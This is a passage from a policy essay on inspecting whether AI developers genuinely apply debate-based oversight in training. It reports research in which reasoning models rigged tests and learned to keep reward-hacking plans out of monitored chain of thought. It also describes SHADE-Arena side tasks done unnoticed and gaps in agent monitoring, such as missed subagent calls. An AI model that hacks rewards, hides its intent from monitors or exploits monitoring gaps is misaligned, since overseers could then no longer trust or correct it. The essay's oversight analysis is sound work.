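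The timing of an inspection can also bias it. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to invite reviewers when they expect good results, and that a predictable schedule gives developers time to curate documents.

#### Definitions fixed after the results

Suppose that in 3% of the sampled debates the critic wrote nothing. Northmoor says the critic had no objection in these cases, while the inspector says they don't count as debates. If nobody agreed beforehand whether such cases count, whoever decides that now also decides the verdict.

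Inspectors can abuse this freedom too. An inspector who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm on a faultless run.

The parties should therefore fix the definitions, the tests and the pass mark before training starts. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training, participants post a "blueprint" of their data, model design, settings and procedure in advance. But Northmoor shouldn't set the pass mark alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should be able to define the measures and criteria themselves, rather than only confirm the ones a company has chosen.

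#### Records that don't match the run

An advance declaration and a random draw are little help if the records are false. An inspector can test the records by restarting training from a saved state, repeating a short stretch and checking whether the result is close enough to the recorded one. Repeating the whole run and comparing the finished models would not work because, as *SciCheck* explains, two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, both valid. Tightening the tolerance for differences between the repeated and recorded results catches more cheats but also rejects more honest developers.

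*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some forms of cheating leave discrepancies at only a few points in a run, which random sampling is likely to miss. At 64 episodes per update, Northmoor's million episodes produce 15,625 updates. If Northmoor secretly swapped in different weights during one of them, an inspector who re-ran 100 random updates would have a 0.6% chance of picking that one. Also re-running the updates in which the weights moved unusually far would help.

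### What evaluators inside the company could add

An outside inspector depends on the developer's list, but someone with an employee's access can look for what the list leaves out. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents.

In March 2026, one employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks at Anthropic testing its monitoring of internal AI agents. The tests showed that the monitoring missed all calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts), and that changing a single software setting could exclude an agent's traffic from monitoring. A random sample of monitored traffic, however large, could not have revealed either problem.

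Embedded evaluators could look for similar gaps in training, such as a type of task that the debate software skips without recording it. They could ask the engineers who built the environments about exceptions that nobody wrote down. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators test randomly sampled reinforcement learning environments. This should expose few of the developer's secrets, because such data is sensitive mainly in bulk. Evaluators who were permanently present could also check a run while it was still going on, which would make deadlines easier to meet.

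METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI-assisted analysis alone cost roughly $400,000. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. But the two early engagements concerned agent monitoring and a security incident, and neither examined how much of a model's training had used a required method.

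### One inspection from start to verdict

Suppose the rule names coding, computer use, cybersecurity and AI research as risk domains. In each domain, the inspection must have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% or more of the declared debates, and the inspector must report within 30 days of the last update and before release.

Before training, Northmoor and the inspector publish a definition. An episode is faulty if the critic's attack never reached the judge, if the judge or its settings differed from the declaration, or if reversing the verdict leaves the reward unchanged. A critic that reads the answer and states that it has no objection counts as having taken part.

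The inspector tries the test on 200 doctored records and recognises 180 of them, or 90%. A fault present in 1% of episodes will therefore appear to be present in 0.9%. If a single faulty episode meant failure, the formula would give a sample size of 332 in each domain.

That plan would be hard on an honest developer, because large software systems have glitches. If a harmless 0.1% of debates went wrong in every domain, each domain would have a 26% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one of the four failed would be 70%. The parties therefore agree on a larger sample of 860 episodes per domain, and a domain passes if no more than three are faulty.

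| True share of faulty debates | Chance of failing: 332 samples, none allowed | Chance of failing: 860 samples, three allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 54% |
| 1% | 95% | 95% |
| 2% | 99.8% | More than 99.9% |

Both plans catch a 1% fault equally often. The larger one requires about two and a half times the resources and cuts the chance of a false alarm in at least one of the four domains from 70% to about 3%. When the true share is 0.5%, the larger plan is about equally likely to give a pass or a fail, so the parties also agree that a failure will lead to a closer look before the inspector gives a verdict.

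Northmoor commits to its records every day during the run. The day after the last update, a public source of random numbers selects 3,440 episodes. Ten days later, the inspector has found no faulty episodes in coding, one in cybersecurity, two in AI research and 14 in computer use.

Northmoor disputes two of the 14. In both, the critic had read the answer and written only that it had no objection. The published definition covers this case, so the inspector removes both, leaving 12, which is still far more than three.

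The inspector then looks for what the 12 have in common, much as nuclear inspectors plan further sampling after finding a defect. Eleven had run past a time limit, after which the software passed the answer to the judge without waiting for the critic. These timeouts appear in the logs, so the inspector can search all 64,000 declared computer-use debates instead of estimating from a sample. The inspector finds 1,050 without a critic, or 1.6%.

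On day 19 the inspector passes coding, cybersecurity and AI research but reports a shortfall in computer use. Northmoor declared debates in 64,000 of its 80,000 computer-use episodes, exactly the required 80%. Without the 1,050, its coverage was 78.7%.

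## Judging a shortfall once it is found

Northmoor's 78.7% coverage in computer use is a breach, but the percentage doesn't show whether the shortfall made the model worse, which an Illinois auditor would need to know to describe "material deviations". There are no documented debate shortfalls. The closest cases are from 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally let a model's chain of thought reach whatever was scoring it. This broke a rule that companies had mostly set for themselves, and people disagreed about how big the breaches were, when they happened and whether they did any harm.

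### Why developers leave the chain of thought alone

Reasoning models often write down their plans, even plans to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes coding tasks in which a model had to make a set of tests pass and sometimes planned to rig them, writing remarks such as "Let's hack" in its reasoning. OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, to monitor for this, and it caught far more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the first model's actions.

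OpenAI tried lowering a model's reward whenever a monitor flagged cheating. The model cheated somewhat less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor caught almost none of the remaining cheating because the model had learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning. The monitor read only the reasoning, so one that also saw the actions would have caught some of the cheating. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought. It found that light pressure could improve a model, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when the model had started hiding its intent.

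*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes more recent evidence from a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came from it. Hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the scorer, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of them in the first run.

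The 61% figure is easy to misread because it counts words, not hacks. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the solution features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer that tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

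### What Anthropic disclosed

The error behind Anthropic's 8% figure for Claude Mythos Preview affected office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic reported that it had trained two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with the same error in place. Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at reasoning without showing it or at keeping secrets.

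Exposed reasoning doesn't always affect the reward. A program that only checks whether a file is in the right folder gives the same reward whether or not it has access to the model's reasoning. But Anthropic says the reasoning was sometimes exposed to preference models, which score how good an answer is and could easily give a lower score when the reasoning stated an intention to cheat. An inspector would want to know how many of the exposed episodes were scored by a preference model.

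Two of Anthropic's tests help assess the harm. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, it did no worse at mathematics, so it wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words, at least in that subject. The other test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can carry out a side task unnoticed. The model succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, up from roughly zero for earlier models. It's hard to say how much of that rise came from the error. Comparing the model with Opus 4.6 can't isolate the effect, because Opus 4.6 was less capable and its training had the same error.

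Redwood Research lists two other incidents. The smaller exposure in Opus 4.6, in under 0.01% of samples, came from a separate error and was concentrated near the end of training. The scorer also had access to Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood argues that after noticing the small Opus 4.6 error, Anthropic should have reworked its process to prevent a repeat.

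Anthropic does not believe these and other errors in developing Mythos Preview pose significant safety risks at the model's level of capability, though it concedes that they reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient" for more capable models. Redwood Research says in Anthropic's defence that the company's safety claims don't rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. Redwood also doesn't consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work.

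### What OpenAI found in its own training

In the same critique, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system that automatically detects such mistakes, ran it on past training runs, and found that some AI graders had been able to read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (episodes).

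OpenAI had two lines of evidence that this did little harm. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it, but had slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, a measure of how well a monitor can catch a model's misbehaviour, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

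Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence. It rules out a large effect on the grader, which had been a real possibility.

### How a tiny share can still be a lot of training

The evidence can't rule out a small effect on the grader that added up over a very long run. Redwood Research points out that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so OpenAI's comparison would miss an effect of 1%. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have come to ten trillion tokens. If it did, and the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected 1.5%, that is 0.015% of the run, or 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this is plausibly more reinforcement learning than almost any published study has used to measure how quickly such pressure makes a chain of thought unreliable.

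The estimate assumes that pressure scales simply, so that a long run in which the reasoning rarely matters changes the model about as much as a short run in which only the reasoning matters. Redwood Research says the simplest version of reinforcement learning theory predicts this. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but expects that the teams who train frontier models know much more.

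Redwood also describes how the damage could stay hidden. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had misaligned goals and mentioned them in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized the model only in those trajectories. Over the run, the model would learn not to mention its goals. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitorability score wouldn't change. These trajectories would make up 0.0015% of the run (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times too high), or about 150 million tokens on the same guess. Redwood thinks that if the model tried to do something damaging, its reasoning would probably still reveal it. OpenAI would mainly have lost an early warning that the model had such goals. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

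OpenAI addressed the question of quantity with experiments in which graders put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of its released models. The properties OpenAI looked at, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, didn't change substantially. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties, but cautions that rare confessions may disappear much faster than a general tone.

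OpenAI could settle most of this. It knows how much reinforcement learning the exposure affected, but that figure is commercially sensitive. It could also publish the average difference between scores given with and without seeing the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of the reward. Redwood Research asks for that number, which is close to the relative pull an inspector would use to measure the weight of an overseer's verdict. New experiments could test how much pressure it takes to suppress rare admissions of bad intent. If OpenAI's records from before the exposure show that its models never made such admissions, the exposure had none to suppress.

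Even without these answers, Redwood Research concludes that serious damage was unlikely. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have added about deploying the models. Redwood estimates a very roughly 3% chance that the exposure taught them to keep quiet about misaligned goals or something similarly worrying. It suspects that other causes do more to make reasoning unreliable, including training on earlier models' outputs and rewards for final answers, which tend to change the reasoning too, so it thinks outsiders shouldn't focus too heavily on this one mistake. That ranking of risks is fair, but accidental grading is also the cause that a developer can most easily find and remove.

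### From a breach to a verdict

These disputes suggest an order of work for an inspector who has found a shortfall.

The inspector first measures the shortfall's **size**, as both the number and the share of episodes affected. They then narrow the count to episodes where the fault could have changed the reward. If the fault was exposed reasoning, the inspector leaves out episodes scored by a program that ignores the reasoning. If a debate was missing, the inspector can have the developer hold it late and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

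**Concentration** in a few kinds of task can make a small shortfall serious, but it can also make the effects easier to investigate. Anthropic's error stayed within three kinds of task, so the rest of the training offers a comparison. The error exposed the model's reasoning to scorers in office work but not in coding. If the model admits to shortcuts less often in office work, the error may be the cause. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ in other ways and a habit learned in one may spread to the other.

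**Timing** matters because a fault near the end of training, like the smaller one in Opus 4.6, is followed by little further training that could reduce its effect.

A **measured effect** is worth more than any of these, provided the test can detect the harm in question. Sometimes no such test exists yet. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which nobody knew at release because the benchmark for it didn't exist. A developer should therefore save versions of the model from before and after the fault so that somebody can test them later. Comparing one model generation with the next is a poor substitute, because a decline between them may have nothing to do with the breach. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI agents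 easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

**Retraining** deals with that problem. The developer goes back to a version saved before the fault, repeats the training without the fault and compares the two results, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant. The comparison is only as good as the tests used, so if OpenAI's score can't detect a lost confession, comparing two models' scores won't reveal one. If a full rerun is too expensive, the developer could make the fault much worse in a smaller copy. If the copy behaves normally with twenty times the exposure to the fault, the original fault probably did little.

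The verdict also depends on what the inspector assumes about **undisclosed facts**. When Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's account, it looked very reasonable if Redwood assumed the best about whatever was missing, and a bit worse if Redwood ignored every claim that OpenAI hadn't backed with evidence. If Redwood assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to persuade, the account was "absolutely not convincing". Redwood's own assessment is closest to the second approach, which suits an outsider who can't demand information. An inspector with a legal right to the records can be stricter. If the developer has a number and won't show it even in confidence, the inspector should assume it is unfavourable.

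**Repetition** is evidence about the developer more than about the model. Two separate errors exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning, and finding the small one did not lead Anthropic to the large one before it had also affected Mythos Preview. A fault can also carry over from one model to the next without anyone repeating it. Anthropic trains its models early on with transcripts from older models, which were themselves trained this way, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Repairing the latest run wouldn't remove a habit inherited this way.

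Here is how this might go for Northmoor, with invented findings.

| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| Size | 1,050 computer-use debates without a critic; held late, the debate reverses the verdict in 63 |
| Concentration | Nearly all had run past the time limit |
| Timing | 0.5% of computer-use debates in the first half of the run, 2.8% in the second |
| Measured effect | The final model cheats on 9% of long tasks and 4% of short ones |
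| Retraining | A copy retrained from the halfway point, with no time limit, cheats on 4% of both |
| Disclosure | The inspector found the fault; Northmoor handed over its logs within a day |
| Repetition | None known |

Missing critics became more than five times as common during the run, as one would expect if the model had learned that slow, tangled work never gets a critic. Results from the retrained copy support this explanation. Northmoor should therefore repeat the second half of its computer-use training before release, even though it missed the threshold by only 1.3 percentage points, a shortfall an inspector might have excused based on size alone. Fixing the software and recording the breach would have been enough if the same 1,050 gaps had come from random crashes spread evenly over the run and the tests had found no difference between long and short tasks.

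### Error or avoidance?

None of those findings shows why the time limit was there. The training logs would be identical whether an engineer copied the limit from another project without thinking about the critic, or a manager noticed that long debates were expensive and chose a limit that would quietly get rid of them.

The difference is what people knew, so the inspector has to look at the code's change history, internal messages and any alerts. If an engineer reported in week two that critics were timing out and nobody acted, the fault was no longer a simple error from that point. Switching off the timeout alert would be worse. A developer that deliberately avoids finding out about a fault should be treated as if it knew.

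Motive is weaker evidence that a shortfall was deliberate. The time limit saved Northmoor money, but many accidental bugs save money too. Even exposing the chain of thought can benefit a developer, since the penalised model in OpenAI's 2025 experiment solved more tasks honestly, yet nobody has suggested that the 2026 exposures were deliberate. Looking at many errors together is more informative, because accidental ones should sometimes work against the developer, for instance by causing the same episode to be debated twice. If every bug in Northmoor's records saved computing power, the inspector would have good reason to be suspicious.

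The inspector should also ask how easily the developer could have prevented the fault. Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the larger exposure in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours by reading the sort of random sample discussed earlier. A process to catch most faulty environments before training might have taken one person a couple of weeks to build. Redwood speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. If so, the fault came from carelessness rather than bad luck or avoidance. The Opus 4 case is different because the company hadn't decided whether it had a rule, so it can't be said to have avoided one. A developer could exploit this by leaving its rules vague. The simplest defence is to make one named person answerable for each rule.

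How a developer responds to the discovery also matters. Anthropic published its errors. OpenAI searched for its own, showed Redwood Research a draft, and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Companies that want to hide a breach don't act this way, although a cynical company could disclose its harmless breaches and hide the rest.

### Whether the consequence should differ

The cause of a shortfall doesn't change its effect on the model, so any duty to re-test, retrain or delay the release should depend only on that effect, even if the shortfall was accidental.

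Penalties are different because they are meant to change what developers do next. Suppose that skipping debates saves Northmoor $2 million and that an inspection has a 95% chance of detecting this. Any penalty below about $2.1 million leaves the cheating profitable on average, and Illinois can charge at most $1 million for a first violation. The penalty for deliberate avoidance therefore needs to be tied to what the developer saved.

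The same penalty for honest mistakes would discourage developers from looking for them. OpenAI learned of its exposure because it built a tool to search for one. Suppose a developer suspects a fault that would bring a $1 million penalty if an inspector found it, and it puts the chance of that at 20%. Keeping quiet would cost it $200,000 on average, so if the penalty for a fault it reports itself is higher than that, it does better not to look. If inspections caught 95% of faults, reporting would be the better choice at any penalty below $950,000. The weaker the inspections, the lower the penalty for self-reported faults must be to encourage developers to come forward.

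There is a case for ignoring intent altogether, because it is hard to prove and may become harder to find. Redwood Research expects mistakes like Anthropic's to become more likely as companies hand more of their development to AI systems, which seem likely to miss them. If one AI agent wrote the time limit and another approved it, there may be no manager whose motive anyone could examine. Penalties that start low for a reported first fault and rise steeply for each repeat would avoid much of this problem. Northmoor would face a small penalty for its first missing critics if it had reported them itself. If the same time limit turned up in its next run, the penalty would be much larger, and the inspector wouldn't have to prove intent.

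## Writing the requirement

Northmoor's inspector could reach a verdict because someone had already written down what counted as a debate, how many debates each kind of task needed and when the duty ended. Someone writing a new requirement first has to choose what kind of rule to put those details in.

### Three forms of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules that prescribe what a firm does, rules that prescribe the result, and rules that make the firm write its own plan for reaching a public goal. For Northmoor, these three kinds of rule could read "train with debate", "the model must cheat on fewer than 1% of test tasks", and "publish a plan for keeping the model honest, and follow it".

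Prescribing the method works best when firms are alike and their technology is stable, while prescribing the result works when the regulator can easily measure it. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring plans, because firms know more than the regulator about what would work. Frontier AI fits that case fairly well, since training methods change within months and nobody can easily measure a model's honesty. The American state laws that rely on company frameworks are requirements of this kind.

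Each form tends to invite a different kind of token compliance. A prescribed method mainly invites nominal application, because a developer can usually find a cheaper version of whatever the rule names. A prescribed result invites partial application, in which the developer oversees the work the tests cover and saves money on the rest. A plan invites stage-limited application, because the developer decides at which stage the plan ends. A weak enough plan would also permit the other two.

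Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to explain when firms will follow their own plans. A firm decides whether to pay for planning, and learns only afterward whether carrying out the plan would make or lose money. Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of their projects anyway. Requiring only a plan can work when the projects save money. Debate mostly costs the developer money, so a rule also has to enforce carrying out the plan.

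But enforcing only that can backfire. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a $1 million saving, worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a $2 million measure the regulator will force the firm to take, planning loses $100,000 on average, and the firm would rather not plan. Northmoor faces the same choice when it decides whether to test its judge, since a bad result could commit it to a much more expensive one. The rule therefore has to require the test as well as the repair.

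Regulators can also combine the forms. American meat plants must identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any failure. The Department of Agriculture also sets its own limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, but doesn't rely on them alone because inspectors can test only a few samples and meat sometimes ships before the results arrive.

In 2001, a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's powers, because they partly measured contamination that was on the meat before it reached the plant. A developer could similarly fail a test of its finished AI model because of faults inherited from somebody else's base model, so a drafter should check that the regulator has the power to set such a test.

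### Why not just test the finished model?

A rule that prescribed only the result would avoid the arguments about judges and episodes. Northmoor could train however it liked, as long as the finished model passed.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can't verify the claims that matter most. A model that hides a goal whenever it is being tested produces the same results as a model without that goal, so passing can't show that the goal is absent. They accept that these tests are good evidence for narrower claims, such as that a model has a certain capability or stays within set limits on bias.

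Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, such as results from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In one set of experiments they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent inspectors rarely have the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu describe some of their proposed checks as still aspirational for the largest models. They also concede that a probe may track something that isn't responsible for the behaviour, which they consider the strongest objection to their proposal.

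The best reply is that regulators seldom demand proof that a danger is absent. In aviation and medical devices, they use tests and structured arguments to put a limit on the risk. Seth and Sankarapu answer that failures in those fields are better understood and are constrained by physics or chemistry. This is a good answer if the regulator insists on certifying that a model has no hidden goals, but the regulator could instead ask whether cheating earns more reward than honest work during training. Testers can measure that by giving the judge faulty work they made themselves, so the model has no opportunity to hide anything. The regulator could also ask whether the safeguards around the model would limit the damage if it did have a hidden goal.

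Seth and Sankarapu's argument rules out a requirement based only on final tests, but it doesn't justify one based only on the method. A perfect record of ten million debates wouldn't prove that a model has no hidden goals either. A drafter should therefore require the method, test how strong it is, and use tests of the finished model mainly to catch failures, because a failed test is much stronger evidence of a problem than a pass is that there is none.

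### Rules against token human involvement

Data-protection lawyers have dealt with nominal oversight for years. European law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, such as an automatic refusal of credit, and a firm might try to escape the restriction by paying someone to click "approve". The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines that rule this out. Under them, a firm can't avoid the law "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

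"Meaningful" is hard to apply without more detail. Nearly seven years after the law took effect, the Dutch consultation acknowledged that nobody had fully defined the term. The authority published guidance that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes a four-part framework under which reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm didn't use.

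The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes meaningful oversight from effective oversight, two ideas that a drafter could easily confuse. Oversight is meaningful if the person takes an active part that improves decisions and isn't a "symbolic gesture". It is effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. One of the EDPS's examples, retold in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, describes a problem that an inspector would have missed by checking only formal powers. Advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often prevented them from doing so.

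Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is automated assessment of a person. Ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful, so the UK can update the details without passing a new Act. That would suit a field where methods go out of date quickly.

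None of these texts sets a number, and the obvious one, the override rate, would be misleading. If a reviewer overrides 1% of decisions, the reviewer may be approving them without checking, or the system may be good. Planted errors would distinguish the two cases, as they do for an AI judge. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) take a similar view of claims about oversight in general. They describe set-ups where people are included as a formality and the system was never built to respect their judgement. They want anyone who claims to supervise an AI system to state the goals of that supervision and how the system achieves them.

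### What happened in New York City

New York City tried precise wording in Local Law 144, which has been in force since July 2023 and covers software used in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. They must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The city's rules define which tools count. The software must produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and the employer must use it in one of three ways:

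- as the only factor in the decision
- as one factor among several, with more weight than any other
- to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement

An employer could weight the score at 40% and the interview at 45%, and argue that the law doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its procedures.

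Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Eighteen had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Nobody could show that these low numbers reflected mass disobedience, because an employer with no audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell a breach from an exemption.

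A later search found more audits but the same pattern. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software meets the city's definition, which industry lobbying helped to shape. Some audits also left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and the paper shows that including them could often change whether a tool appeared to be biased.

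Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes it as generally more aggressive now. Better enforcement can help with bad audits, but the law still won't cover tools that its definition excludes.

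A rule on training could fail in the same way. If it applied only where debate was "the main source of reward", Northmoor could avoid it by giving debate less weight. The rule should therefore depend on what the model is and what it is trained to do. Developers should also have to declare which models they consider exempt, and why, so that they can't exempt a model by not mentioning it.

### Policies nobody follows and policies that achieve nothing

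Sociologists have studied token compliance since the 1970s. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep them separate from daily work. These structures earn the organisation respect whether or not anyone uses them.

In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two ways a policy can fail. In the first, an organisation has a policy but doesn't carry it out. In the second, it carries out the policy faithfully, with real staff and budgets, but the policy does little for its stated goal. They argued that the second becomes more common as organisations face more monitoring, because monitors can see activity more easily than results.

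Partial and stage-limited application belong to the first kind, since some of the training that should have been debated wasn't. Nominal application belongs to the second. Northmoor's staff might spend months running debates before a judge that accepts almost everything, and might sincerely believe they were making the model safer. Checking more often that the debates took place would only encourage them to hold more. To avoid this, a rule has to require measuring how the debates affect the reward.

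### A model clause

Coglianese and Lazer describe a tradeoff that every drafter faces between flexibility and ease of enforcement. Under the Massachusetts law, firms must evaluate "appropriate" technologies, a term an inspector may struggle to enforce without being arbitrary. Very detailed rules are easier to enforce but leave firms little room to find something better. The clause below is specific about counting and testing but leaves the choice of judge, the number of votes and the number of rounds to the developer. Its figures are illustrative and follow the reasoning above on coverage, strength, later training and inspection.

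1. *Purpose.* The developer must train the model with debate so that, in every risk domain and until the last change to the model's weights, faulty work earns less reward than honest work.
2. *Coverage.* The risk domains are coding, computer use, cybersecurity and AI research. In each stage of training, the developer must debate at least 90% of all episodes and at least 80% of those in each risk domain. It must meet both minimums by episodes and by tokens the model wrote, counting only episodes that contributed to a weight update. It must choose at random which episodes in a risk domain to leave out.
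3. *Strength.* At the start of each stage and after every tenth of it, the inspector must test the overseer on work by the latest version of the model and on secret cases. In each risk domain, the overseer must penalise at least 80% of episodes with a serious fault and at most 10% of sound ones. Faulty work must also earn a lower average reward than honest attempts at the same tasks, counting every part of the reward and both debated and undebated episodes.
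4. *Stages.* A new stage begins when the developer changes what supplies the reward, adds a kind of task or gives the model new tools. The training of any model that the developer built and used as a teacher is also a stage. Before each release, the model must score no more than 5% below its level after the last debated stage.
5. *Exceptions.* The developer may leave tasks outside the risk domains out of the 90% minimum if a program checks the answers and the model cannot tamper with it. It must declare these tasks before the stage begins and publish its coverage with and without them.
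6. *Other methods.* The developer may replace debate with any method that meets sections 2 and 3, after giving the regulator 30 days' notice.
7. *Reporting.* Each year, the developer must state which of its models this clause covers and why it does not cover the others. It must publish its percentages and give the inspector the records behind them. It must report a shortfall within 14 days of discovering it. It pays no fine for a first shortfall that it reports in time and repairs, unless it caused the shortfall deliberately.
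8. *Avoidance.* An arrangement that meets the figures but defeats section 1 is a breach. The developer may ask the regulator about an arrangement in advance and rely on the answer. The first time the regulator objects to a new kind of arrangement, the developer must repair the training but pays no fine, unless it knew that the arrangement defeated section 1.

Section 6 answers the complaint that a rule naming a method will soon be out of date. If a better method than debate appears next spring, a developer can switch to it in a month, provided it passes the same tests. The tests may go out of date more slowly, because they compare the overseer with whatever model is in training, but they will still need revising if a future method doesn't work through rewards.

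### Four developers under the clause

Four fictional developers show how the clause works. Three each use one of the shortcuts, and the fourth, Quenby, is only trying to save money honestly.

| Developer | Episodes | Share debated | Further facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnley | 2,000,000 | 97% | The judge catches 35% of serious faults |
| Oxmere | 1,500,000 | 94% | Only 45% of cybersecurity episodes had a debate |
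| Fellbrook | 860,000 | 93% | No debates after the July release |
| Quenby | 500,000 | 55% | 200,000 episodes were maths problems with an answer key |

A rule that looked only at the share debated would praise Tarnley and punish Quenby.

#### Tarnley's weak judge

Tarnley's application is nominal, and it fails section 3 because its judge misses most serious faults. Tarnley then switches to a judge that catches 84% of them and penalises 8% of sound work, which meets both error limits. But the judge's verdict has a weight of only 0.1 in the reward. In coding tests, cheating raises the model's chance of passing from 50% to 95%, which adds 0.45 to the average reward, and the verdict reduces that gain by only about 0.07. Tarnley still fails because the model still earns more reward by cheating. To pass, it has to raise the weight above about 0.61, or give the task reward only when the judge approves.

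Tarnley might then tune its judge to catch exactly 80% of the faults in the inspector's test. Numbers in rules do become targets. In hiring, American regulators treat it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, yet nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. They think this may be partly because employers can decide whether the law applies to them, and they note that employers and developers have strong incentives to aim for 0.8.

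The secret cases in section 3 make it harder for developers to settle just above each minimum, but won't prevent it. The drafter should therefore set the minimums high enough that the safety argument still holds, with some margin, when developers barely exceed them.

#### Oxmere's missing domain

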